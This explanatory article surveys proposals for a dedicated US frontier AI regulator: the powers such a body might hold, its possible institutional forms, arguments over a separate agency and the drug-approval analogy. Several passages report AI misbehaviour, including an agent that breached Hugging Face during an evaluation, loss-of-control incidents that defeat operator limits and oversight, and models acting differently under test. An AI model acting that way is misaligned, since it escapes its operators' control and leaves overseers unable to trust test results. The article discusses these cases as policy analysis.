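# Proposals for a dedicated frontier AI safety regulator, and why they were made and dropped

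## What would a dedicated frontier AI regulator do?

A dedicated frontier AI regulator would be a public body whose main job is to oversee the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, with legal powers over the companies that develop them. Aviation and nuclear power have had such regulators for decades. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and AI companies have repeatedly proposed one for AI, but most of the proposals have lapsed or been weakened. As of December 2026, the United States has a small federal testing centre with no binding powers, a few state laws, and no federal statute on frontier AI.

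### Which models, and which risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and computer code, and they increasingly work as "agents", using software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

"Most capable" makes a poor legal test because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has built and examined it. Legislators have therefore looked for something they can measure in advance. They usually choose a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies, often 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that figure, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months. The threshold therefore covers developers with very large data centres but not university laboratories. It is only a proxy,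 since a later, more efficient model may be just as dangerous even if it is trained with less computation.

Some drafts set their thresholds in dollars instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Because a newly trained model has earned nothing, the revenue test would exclude it when its developer knows least about it, unless officials treated it as a new version of an older system.

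A dedicated frontier AI regulator would deal with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or enormous economic damage. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, gives a typical list: cybersecurity, biosecurity, "uplift" towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Uplift is the help a model gives to someone who could not otherwise have built the weapon. The regulator would leave most complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or copyright breaches, to other bodies.

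Unlike weapons and most cyberattacks, loss of control doesn't require a person with bad intentions to use the model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the working definition that three federal agencies gave it in October 2026. Under that definition, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent with planted instructions. Incidents close to this definition have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation.

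### A ladder of powers

An early paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), described three approaches: self-regulation with certification, a supervisory authority that enforces mandates, and licences to release, and perhaps to develop, frontier models. Later bills suggest a more detailed range of powers. A regulator might receive reports, test models, issue guidance, write binding rules, grant licences, impose fines or order a model stopped. A hypothetical model named Heron can illustrate what each power would change. A company starts training Heron in January, tries it out among its own staff in June and plans to release it in September.

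If the regulator can only receive reports, the company can train Heron as it likes and must only report what it finds. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days to report an incident. Suppose the company discovers in July that Heron is very good at finding unknown flaws in banking software. Officials would learn this from the company's report, perhaps in time to warn the banks, but they could not delay the September release.

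Testing lets officials assess Heron themselves instead of relying on the company's reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, already tests models with companies' consent. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But no law obliges anyone in the government or the companies to act on the findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. A statute could make access to the model compulsory or, separately, attach a consequence to a bad result. If it only made access compulsory, the company would still make the September decision.

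Guidance would apply to Heron earlier, in January. The document that defined loss-of-control incidents also lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. They include restricting the network addresses an agent can reach, building a way to shut it down quickly, and assessing the risks before a training run. Heron's developer could adopt any or none of them. The practices may still matter indirectly if a court later has to decide what a careful developer would have done.

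Rulemaking, the power to issue binding rules under a statute, would turn such advice into a duty. It also lets an agency revise the details without waiting for the legislature, which is useful because a threshold for AI can become outdated within a year or two. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards and update key definitions. Without this power, the developer largely writes its own standard. California's law, as Tam summarises it in *United States*, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or current proposal requires those practices to be adequate to the risks. Under binding rules, Heron's developer would have to meet an outside standard for, say, isolating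 its test computers before the June trials.

Under licensing, Heron stays off the market if the regulator does nothing, whereas under ordinary rules it goes on sale in September. A licence can apply to the company, the training run or the release. Representative Pramila Jayapal's October 2026 proposal combines the first and third. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need approval before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Only a training licence would have stopped Heron in January. This matters for loss of control because an agent can do damage from inside the company long before customers use it.

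How well a fine deters violations depends on how much the violator earns. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that barely meets the bill's revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day, which is less than the maximum ordinary fine. If Heron earned $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, its owner could pay even the higher fine from that revenue.

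The last power is to order a shutdown. If Heron, on sale since September, started breaking into other companies' systems in October, the same bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. This would work as long as the developer ran Heron on computers it controlled. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, no order to the developer could recall the copies held by other people. The bill also would not have covered Heron in July, before it went on sale, because it applies only to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

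A government need not adopt these powers in order. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI saw as together amounting to a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Formally, the administration acted against Anthropic through export controls, a Commerce Department power that is not specific to AI safety. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The government could therefore block a release in practice, although Congress had set no safety standard that a developer could meet to avoid it.

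### Five kinds of institution

Many people first picture an independent commission holding these powers. Several members would serve fixed terms and decide by vote, as at the Federal Trade Commission or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This structure is meant to give their decisions some independence from the president.

The head of an office inside a department answers to a cabinet secretary, who answers to the president. Such an office can still be powerful. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report carried by Independent en Español, contrasts it with CAISI. This form does not always require a new office. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would give its powers to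 an existing department.

An evaluation institute tests models and gives advice, but developers have no legal duty to follow it. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute are both examples, though the British body seems to have more influence. It feeds its work to regulators and to the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models credit it with finding several vulnerabilities and credit CAISI with none. An institute's influence therefore does not depend only on legal power.

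A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority and its predecessors have regulated American stockbrokers this way for decades, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent verification organisations, which appear in several AI bills, are private bodies that government licenses or registers to check developers' safety measures, but they make no rules. The draft Great American AI Act would require every large developer to hire at least one, though Transformer notes that the developer would not have to follow its recommendations.

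An attorney general can enforce AI safety law without a specialised body. The legislature writes duties into a statute, and the attorney general, the chief law officer of the state or country, sues companies that breach them. This is cheap and quick to set up, but an attorney general's office employs lawyers and seldom anyone who can test a model, and it normally acts after a breach. The Justice Department announced one example, its Super Intelligence Task Force, in November 2026. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes how it coordinates investigations and cases under existing law, which means it places no new safety duties on developers.

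Drafters often combine these forms. The Great American AI Act would have put a Commerce Department office in charge, left checking to private verifiers, and let the federal and state attorneys general bring cases.

### What people call an "agency"

Officials and journalists use the word "agency" for most of this range. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) applied it to the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, while explaining that CAISI would stay within NIST. A House bill calls for a study of CAISI as a "standalone agency within the department", although in the stricter sense a standalone agency belongs to no department. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October 2026 is, despite its name, a task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and its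 job is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies and the public. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* mentions no authority to test a model, fine a developer or block a release.

A reader can therefore learn little about a proposal from its label, and has to look at its powers, its place in government and its funding. Funding is the easiest to overlook. CAISI depends on an annual appropriation of about $10 million, which Congress can cut. Jayapal's charter authority would be funded by fees from the companies it charters, which would free it from the yearly budget but make its income depend on the industry it supervises.

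CAISI has been renamed twice, but its powers have not changed. The Commerce Department set it up under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that an executive order had directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Bills and articles from before the second renaming call it CAISI.

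NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks in almost the same words as the Commerce Department's 2025 list. The centre develops guidelines, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluates American and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an unusual duty for a body that some legislators want to turn into a regulator.

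In November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report. The halt may not have been total, since NIST's list of the centre's work includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. Other federal arrangements are also voluntary. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the autumn leading companies signed an accord with the president that commits them to work with independent auditors.

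The binding laws so far have come from the states of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. The nearest equivalent in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act draft and was still being rewritten by Trahan at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation but warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

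## Why do advocates want a separate agency?

Legal scholars were arguing for an AI agency years before the first frontier models. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compared legislatures, agencies and courts, and proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, went further and proposed banning the sale of certain algorithms until an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them. Companies joined in later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

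Advocates often conflate the claim that government needs legal powers over AI developers with the claim that a new, separate agency should hold them. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, made a detailed early case for the powers but, in a footnote, took no position on whether a new or an existing agency should hold them. Most of the advocates' arguments support the powers more strongly than they support a separate agency.

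### Developers know more than the public

Outsiders mostly see an AI developer's finished product, and they see its test results, training records and incident reports only if the company chooses to share them. Officials cannot write sensible rules about risks they don't know about, so advocates conclude that a public body needs the power to demand information. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but did not explicitly ask for a new agency.

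Anderljung and his co-authors treat this kind of visibility as one of three building blocks of regulation, alongside safety standards and ways to make developers comply. Officials could get it through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits or legal protection for whistleblowers. None of these requires a new agency, since a statute could require the reports to go to an existing department.

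Developers also don't fully know what their own models can do. Users of earlier language models discovered, for example, that a model solved some problems much better if they asked it to reason step by step. A regulator that only collected a developer's files would miss whatever the developer had missed, so it would need people who could test models themselves.

Government may not be able to hire the experts it needs. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that legislatures and regulators both lack the necessary technical knowledge and proposes that governments make developers buy oversight from private regulators. Scherer concedes that while a technology is young, the researchers building it may be the only people who can judge its risks, and that companies can outbid an agency for them. But existing departments would face the same shortage, and dividing a few experts among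 several departments would make it worse. Tutt expects one national agency to pool talent better than fifty states or ten federal agencies could. That is a good reason to put the work in one office, but that office could be inside the Commerce Department.

### Courts usually act after the harm

People injured by a product can sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. But a court can act only after somebody brings a claim, and a claim normally requires an injury. Advocates argue that if an AI system could do damage that nobody could compensate or reverse, a public body must be able to act before the damage happens.

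Scherer adds that courts learn slowly even after an injury. Lawyers choose cases for the likely payout rather than the danger to the public, each side hires experts who support it, and the jury hears about one accident instead of the technology's overall record. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* adds that AI harms tend to be systemic, that plaintiffs may struggle to prove what caused them, and that some are still only risks. Leaks make the courts' slowness a bigger problem. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, and no later judgment could have recalled them.

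One answer is that liability does work in advance, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act relies on this incentive. A company could sell a system without a certificate, but it would then face strict liability. Victims could recover their whole loss from any company that had developed, distributed, sold or operated the system, without proving carelessness. If the system had a certificate, they would have to prove negligence. Suppose two similar systems, one certified and one not, each cause $50 million of damage although nobody was careless. The maker of the uncertified system could owe all $50 million, while the other maker would owe nothing, so companies would have a strong reason to submit their systems for testing. Scherer's agency would not have the FDA's power to ban a product.

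Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. A developer with $10 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $500 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Scherer acknowledged that FDA-style approval might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk. If frontier models do pose such a risk, his reasoning supports a stronger agency than the one he proposed.

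Courts can also act before harm occurs if a statute lets them. In October 2026 Anthropic was pitching a draft bill under which a federal judge could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. But the judge would still need a technically competent body to find the danger and provide evidence of it, and would rely on outside evaluators and the department for this. Requiring the risk to be imminent would also leave little time to act.

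### Statutes age faster than agency rules

Advocates want legislators to set the goals and leave the details to specialists at an agency, because an agency can change its rules without a new vote in Congress. Scherer would extend this even to the definition of AI, which his agency would have to review periodically. The legislature would still have to ratify any change to the definition, because it determines the scope of the agency's power.

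In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version would set an initial compute threshold of 10^25 operations and require the department's secretary to adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

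Agency rules can be slow too. Before issuing or changing one, a federal agency generally has to prepare a regulatory analysis, get approval from the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, and invite public comment. Scherer admits that a product may cause harm or become obsolete in the meantime. He proposed letting the agency change its testing rules at once and hold the comment period and a confirming vote afterwards.

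The Supreme Court added another obstacle in *Loper Bright* (2024), when it told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sees the Court's decisions since then as an effort to shrink agencies back to a comprehensible size. An AI agency that stretched an old statute to cover a new kind of model would run a real risk of losing in court. Congress could reduce that risk by stating exactly what the agency may update, as the Casar bill does for its threshold. But Congress could give an existing department the same explicit power, so this argument only weakly supports a separate agency.

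### Existing regulators cover uses of AI

The FDA regulates AI in medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates cars, and bank regulators oversee lending. One general model can work in all three fields, and someone who uses it at home to plan an attack is not part of any regulated industry. Advocates conclude that somebody should be responsible for the model itself. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) starts from a similar view, treating AI as a technology to regulate and not only as a set of applications.

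Tutt worries that two agencies could apply different rules to the same algorithm because one company put it in a car and another in a drone, and that neither agency would learn from the other's experience. He also borrows an argument that Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren made for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation to use it, while the Federal Trade Commission was motivated but lacked the authority. Frontier AI has a similar mismatch today. CAISI tests models for serious risks but has no power over developers, and the agencies with power over companies have other missions.

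Opponents reply that existing agencies and liability law are enough. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) points to agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. The Mercatus Center gives the example of the federal robocall statute, which is neutral about technology, so the Federal Communications Commission could make clear that it applies to AI-generated voices. Some critics of the industry also have doubts. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that an approval system could turn into "check-box certification" and draw attention away from powers that agencies already have.

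The reply is strong for fraud, faulty medical devices and biased lending, but much weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The robocall ruling worked because Congress had already restricted the conduct, whereas no federal statute requires developers to check for dangerous capabilities before release. Agencies have also been slow to work out what their existing powers cover. By Mercatus's count, only 12 percent complied with a 2020 executive order that required them to identify their authorities over AI.

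This gap is the best argument for a dedicated regulator, because nobody with legal powers now has this work as a main job. But a new regulator's work would overlap with that of existing agencies. The AI Now Institute points out that these agencies might have to hand over some of their projects or agree on how to share them.

### One body to hold responsible

When several departments share a power, each can blame the others for a failure. With a single regulator, Congress knows whom to summon and a company knows whose decision to challenge. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave advocates a recent example. The controls covered only foreign users, but the company concluded that it had to shut the models down for everyone. The Center for American Progress notes that, ten days earlier, an executive order had said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.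 An article in War on the Rocks criticises the process behind such decisions as opaque and vulnerable to politics, and calls for a statutory AI security review agency.

In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) also want Congress to replace what they call a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". Under their plan, a "designated government entity" would license frontier models after independent auditors checked them against standards from a neutral technical agency, such as NIST. They do not require the licensing entity to be new.

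Caputo's work suggests a problem with relying on a single expert body. As technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, courts and Congress find them harder to understand. The legal response has been to add procedures, which in his view slow agencies without ensuring democratic control. Congress might therefore know whom to question but be unable to judge the answers. Scherer sees a related drawback to independence, which shields experts from electoral pressure but also distances them from voters.

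The James Madison Institute fears abuse more than confusion. It argues that a government that can demand safeguards against cyberweapons today could later demand that a model avoid outputs officials dislike, or explain why it disagrees with federal policy. The institute thinks CAISI's voluntary testing is enough, but officials went beyond that in June. A law could narrow their power by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and giving companies a right of appeal, provided that it also limited the use of export controls. Beier and MacCarthy state that last condition explicitly. Such a law would not settle whether the agency could resist pressure from a president.

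### The comparison with drug approval

Advocates often cite the FDA because Congress waited for disasters before giving it the power to block products. A 1906 law had set minimum standards for purity and labelling, but companies could still sell most medicines without testing them. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer wanted to make sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial drug, easier for children to swallow. It mixed the drug with diethylene glycol, a sweetish liquid better known as antifreeze, and sold the result as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. When people began to die, the company tried to recall the medicine without telling anyone that it was poisonous. According to Tutt, more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which authorised the FDA to review new drugs before sale.

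The 1938 Act left a large gap, because doctors could give an unapproved drug to any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment. An American company had distributed tens of thousands of doses of the sedative thalidomide this way by the time it applied to sell the drug in 1960. The FDA held up the application for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even cursory animal trials. During that year it emerged that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The drug disabled thousands of children worldwide, including a handful in the United States whose mothers had received experimental doses. Congress amended the law in 1962 to require safeguards for human testing and controlled trials of both effectiveness and safety.

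The law now requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective for a stated use, rather than requiring the FDA to prove that it is dangerous. *The Fall of FDA Review* (Aaron, 2023) explains that Congress has prohibited all marketing of products such as drugs until the FDA reviews and approves an application. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market.

It also matters what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a set period, but since 1962 it has had to approve each one. Beier and MacCarthy's plan is closer to the older rule, because an audit would count as approved after a set time. An overworked regulator could then let a dangerous model through by falling behind. This worry is realistic, since Aaron questions whether even the FDA is equipped for its job.

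Tutt thinks the comparison suits machine-learning systems because buyers cannot judge them by inspection, their failures can be serious, and experts may need controlled trials to find out what they do. Approval could also come with conditions, such as allowing a company to sell a driving algorithm only for highway use. Some of the FDA's staged approach to testing could also apply to AI. The FDA requires tests on animals and then on small groups of people before general sale, whereas the Information Professionals Association's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* complains that software often gets only technical checks on new code. A frontier developer could widen access in similar steps, from its own staff to selected customers and then to the public.

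The comparison with drugs fails for AI models that have no single intended use. A drug treats a named condition at a known dose. Tutt was mostly thinking of algorithms with specific tasks, and could suggest that a self-driving system match the safety per mile of a typical vehicle driven in 2012. No such figure exists for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and drafts advertisements. Whether an ability is useful or harmful also depends on the user, since a model that writes good advertising copy can help a propagandist as well as an honest business.

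AI also lacks a real equivalent of the clinical trial. Doctors can give a drug to a sample of patients, compare them with a control group, and expect similar results in similar patients. Testers cannot try a general model on every task, attackers adapt to its safeguards, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. It can also gain abilities after release, when customers train it further or connect it to new tools. A regulator could therefore put the burden of proof on developers, but it could not yet reliably tell them what evidence would meet it.

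The remaining difference is that a model can do damage before its release, through theft or internal use. Drug law still helps here, because the 1962 amendments regulated experiments as well as sales. The thalidomide "experiments" resemble a company's large-scale internal use of an unapproved model. *Frontier AI Regulation* offers two closer precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, carry out security assessments and accept inspections.

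### ControlAI's independent agency

The campaign group ControlAI has drafted one of the most far-reaching American proposals. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn CAISI, which it still calls the US AI Safety Institute, into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department. The president would nominate the agency's commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve staggered terms, with seats split almost equally between the two parties. Fees from AI companies could fund the agency.

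The agency would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in many other proposals. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass that mark in about six days. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 such chips. A site that size would take more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the rule would cover many operators who could not build a frontier model alone. ControlAI wants these operators to track their hardware and identify their customers so that nobody can use the hardware for unlicensed training. The third licence would require companies building applications on a licensed model to declare its purpose and sector, which would restore something like the FDA's intended use.

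ControlAI would also ban some capabilities, whatever the model's size. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve other AI systems. Read literally, the last ban would cover a coding assistant that an AI company's engineers use to build their next model. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model shut down.

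ControlAI is still flexible about where the agency sits. In a footnote, it accepts that Congress might leave the agency in the Commerce Department, move it to another department such as Energy or Homeland Security, or create a coordinating body instead. It rules out only the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions would make it hard for them to deal with American companies.

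### Public opinion

*Frontier AI Regulation* mentions two American polls in a footnote. In January 2022, 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. A later survey, taken in April, found 70 percent support. The footnote doesn't include the questions' wording or the sample sizes, so the difference may come from the questions rather than a change in opinion. Both polls predate the incidents and government interventions of 2026. Even a reliable majority for advance approval would not show that the public wants a new agency, because respondents may not care whether a new body or an existing department grants it.

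## Would a new agency be premature or too costly?

Critics who call a new agency premature may mean that nobody has proved the harms, that no agreed test can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, or that early rules would lock in the wrong approach. People often conflate these claims, although evidence that answers one can fail to answer the others. For instance, a confirmed disaster would prove the harm but wouldn't give officials a way to test the next model.

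### Are the harms real yet?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes the debate about AI and biological weapons as very similar to one from 2010, when the biologist Craig Venter announced what he called the first life form to come out of a computer. Congress held a hearing, and commentators worried that amateurs would soon be building viruses at home, but the disasters they feared did not follow.

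Guha and colleagues' main example is an unpublished study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots, which named possible pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. They conclude that restricting language models might miss the real danger, a kind of error they call "regulatory mismatch", and that inspecting the laboratories that make DNA to order might do more good.

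Comparison with Wikipedia was a fair test of a 2023 chatbot, but it is now out of date. A model that finds unknown flaws in software, as OpenAI's did in 2026, gives help that no encyclopedia can. The question behind the comparison is still the right one, though. A regulator would have to ask how much each new model adds to what a person could already do.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, has opposed a new agency for years. In March 2024 he told a House subcommittee that policy should concern how AI systems perform in practice, and he complained that too much of the debate was about "hypothetical, worst-case scenarios". He counted 436 federal departments with 2.2 million civilian employees and wanted Congress to give them a chance before adding another. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position that experiments should go ahead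 unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

Since Thierer's rule makes an exception for concrete threats, much of the dispute is about whether frontier models now qualify for that exception. The rule works best for harms that society can repair. A government that waits for a concrete case would act only after the first serious failure, which could kill thousands of people. But a regulator that could act on any disaster an official can imagine would have almost no limit on its power, and the synthetic biology scare suggests that experts sometimes misjudge which disasters are close.

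### Can anyone test for safety?

A licensing authority needs a standard for deciding what passes. Guha and colleagues give car crash tests as an example of a good one, because engineers know what road accidents look like and can imitate them. General models are harder to test this way because they have no fixed task, and nobody knows all their uses when training ends. The lack of a fixed task also weakened the comparison with drug approval.

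Updates make licensing harder. Developers often change a model after release to correct errors or close security holes, and any change can alter its behaviour. A regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. If small changes needed one, a company might wait months for permission to fix a dangerous flaw, but a rule covering only very large changes could let a developer win approval for a low-risk model and then substantially change it without a new licence.

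The FDA already faces a smaller version of this problem. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it had begun to let manufacturers describe some future updates in their first application. The approval then covers those updates, but not use on a different group of patients. A manufacturer can manage this for a device that reads one kind of scan, but the developer of a general model would struggle to describe future changes in advance because it can't foresee most of what its customers will do.

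Advocates reply that an agency would build the missing skill. Car safety supports their case. Congress set up a federal car-safety agency in 1966, but the agency didn't start its crash-rating programme until the end of the 1970s. If Congress had waited for reliable ratings before creating the agency, it might have waited much longer. But car crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year by 1966, so engineers had plenty of accidents to study. Frontier AI has produced few serious accidents so far, and companies have kept some of the evidence to themselves.

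Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a law defeats its own purpose if a company must establish that an event was dangerous before it has to report it, because officials collect reports to find that out. Guha and colleagues are cautious about regulation but partly agree. They recommend "adverse event reporting", under which developers would tell the government about failures, much as airlines and drug companies do. They think this would need little technical capacity and would show officials which risks were growing.

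Thierer objects far more to a regulator with a veto than to a government technical office. In September 2025, he proposed that NIST and CAISI lead a standing working group on conflicts between federal and state AI policy, according to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*.

The reply about measurement is therefore a good argument for an institute with guaranteed access to models and incident reports, but a weaker one for licensing, since officials can learn from testing a model without controlling its release. Supporters of licensing can answer that companies already make release decisions using the same imperfect tests. Uncertainty about the tests doesn't settle who should decide, and a company that profits from the release is not an obvious choice. But a regulator relying on those tests would sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

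Beier and MacCarthy see an "emerging consensus" for audits and licensing. They point to Illinois, which has enacted the first requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models. But legislators can agree to require audits without agreeing on what counts as safe. An auditor can check that a developer followed its own safety plan and still not know whether the plan was good enough.

### Collingridge's dilemma

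In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that advocates of early regulation often cite. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Frontier AI seems to fit this pattern, because customers are rebuilding their work around particular models, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back.

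Opponents can use the same argument, because regulators become entrenched too. Companies hire compliance staff and design their products around the rules, and those that have already paid for a licence may not want it to become easier to get. A system built around large training runs could survive long after developers had found ways to produce the same dangerous abilities with less computing power. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* uses the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!", from former Environmental Protection Agency head William Reilly, to describe rules that officials adopt before they understand the problem. It lists a federal AI agency among its concerns.

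Guha and colleagues particularly fear a kind of lock-in where only large corporations could afford to comply, and outsiders might lose the ability to study advanced models as a result. As an example of security work that depends on openness, they cite OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously scans open-source software and has found more than 30,000 issues. Their argument is strongest against restrictions on publishing models and weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would hardly affect outside researchers.

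*Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025) instead proposed that Congress avoid premature regulation through a moratorium that would serve as a "learning period". In Collingridge's terms, the drawback is that the industry keeps growing and becomes harder to change during that period. The government might also learn little unless someone were required to give it information.

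Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. Reporting and testing requirements are easy to defend by that standard. If a reporting duty proves to be a mistake, Congress can repeal it, and companies will have lost some staff time. Licensing is harder to defend, since a model that a regulator wrongly holds back for a year may have no market left. An expiry date on the licensing power would help. The draft Great American AI Act included a similar limit, under which it would have stopped overriding state laws after three years so that Congress had to return to the subject. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses the term "radical optionality" for research and policy that preserve this sort of flexibility.

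Another objection is that early national rules may not achieve much. In a paper published by the Hoover Institution, Koonin distinguishes regulating how people use AI from regulating the development of more capable systems. He thinks people's confidence in regulating use carries over to regulating development, even though development takes place in dozens of countries and no single government can limit what capabilities exist. This is a serious problem for a regulator that hopes to prevent a capability from existing anywhere, but less so for one that wants American companies to run their own experiments safely.

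The government has also intervened in AI while Congress has delayed. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the export controls kept two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days in June, and blames the lack of a standard process for judging security risks. The Cato Institute (2026) makes a similar criticism from a libertarian position. Even a restrictive vetting system created by Congress would have had to give public reasons and allow appeals. A fair test of whether an agency is premature would compare it with these improvised controls, which can also set precedents.

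### The Hugging Face breach

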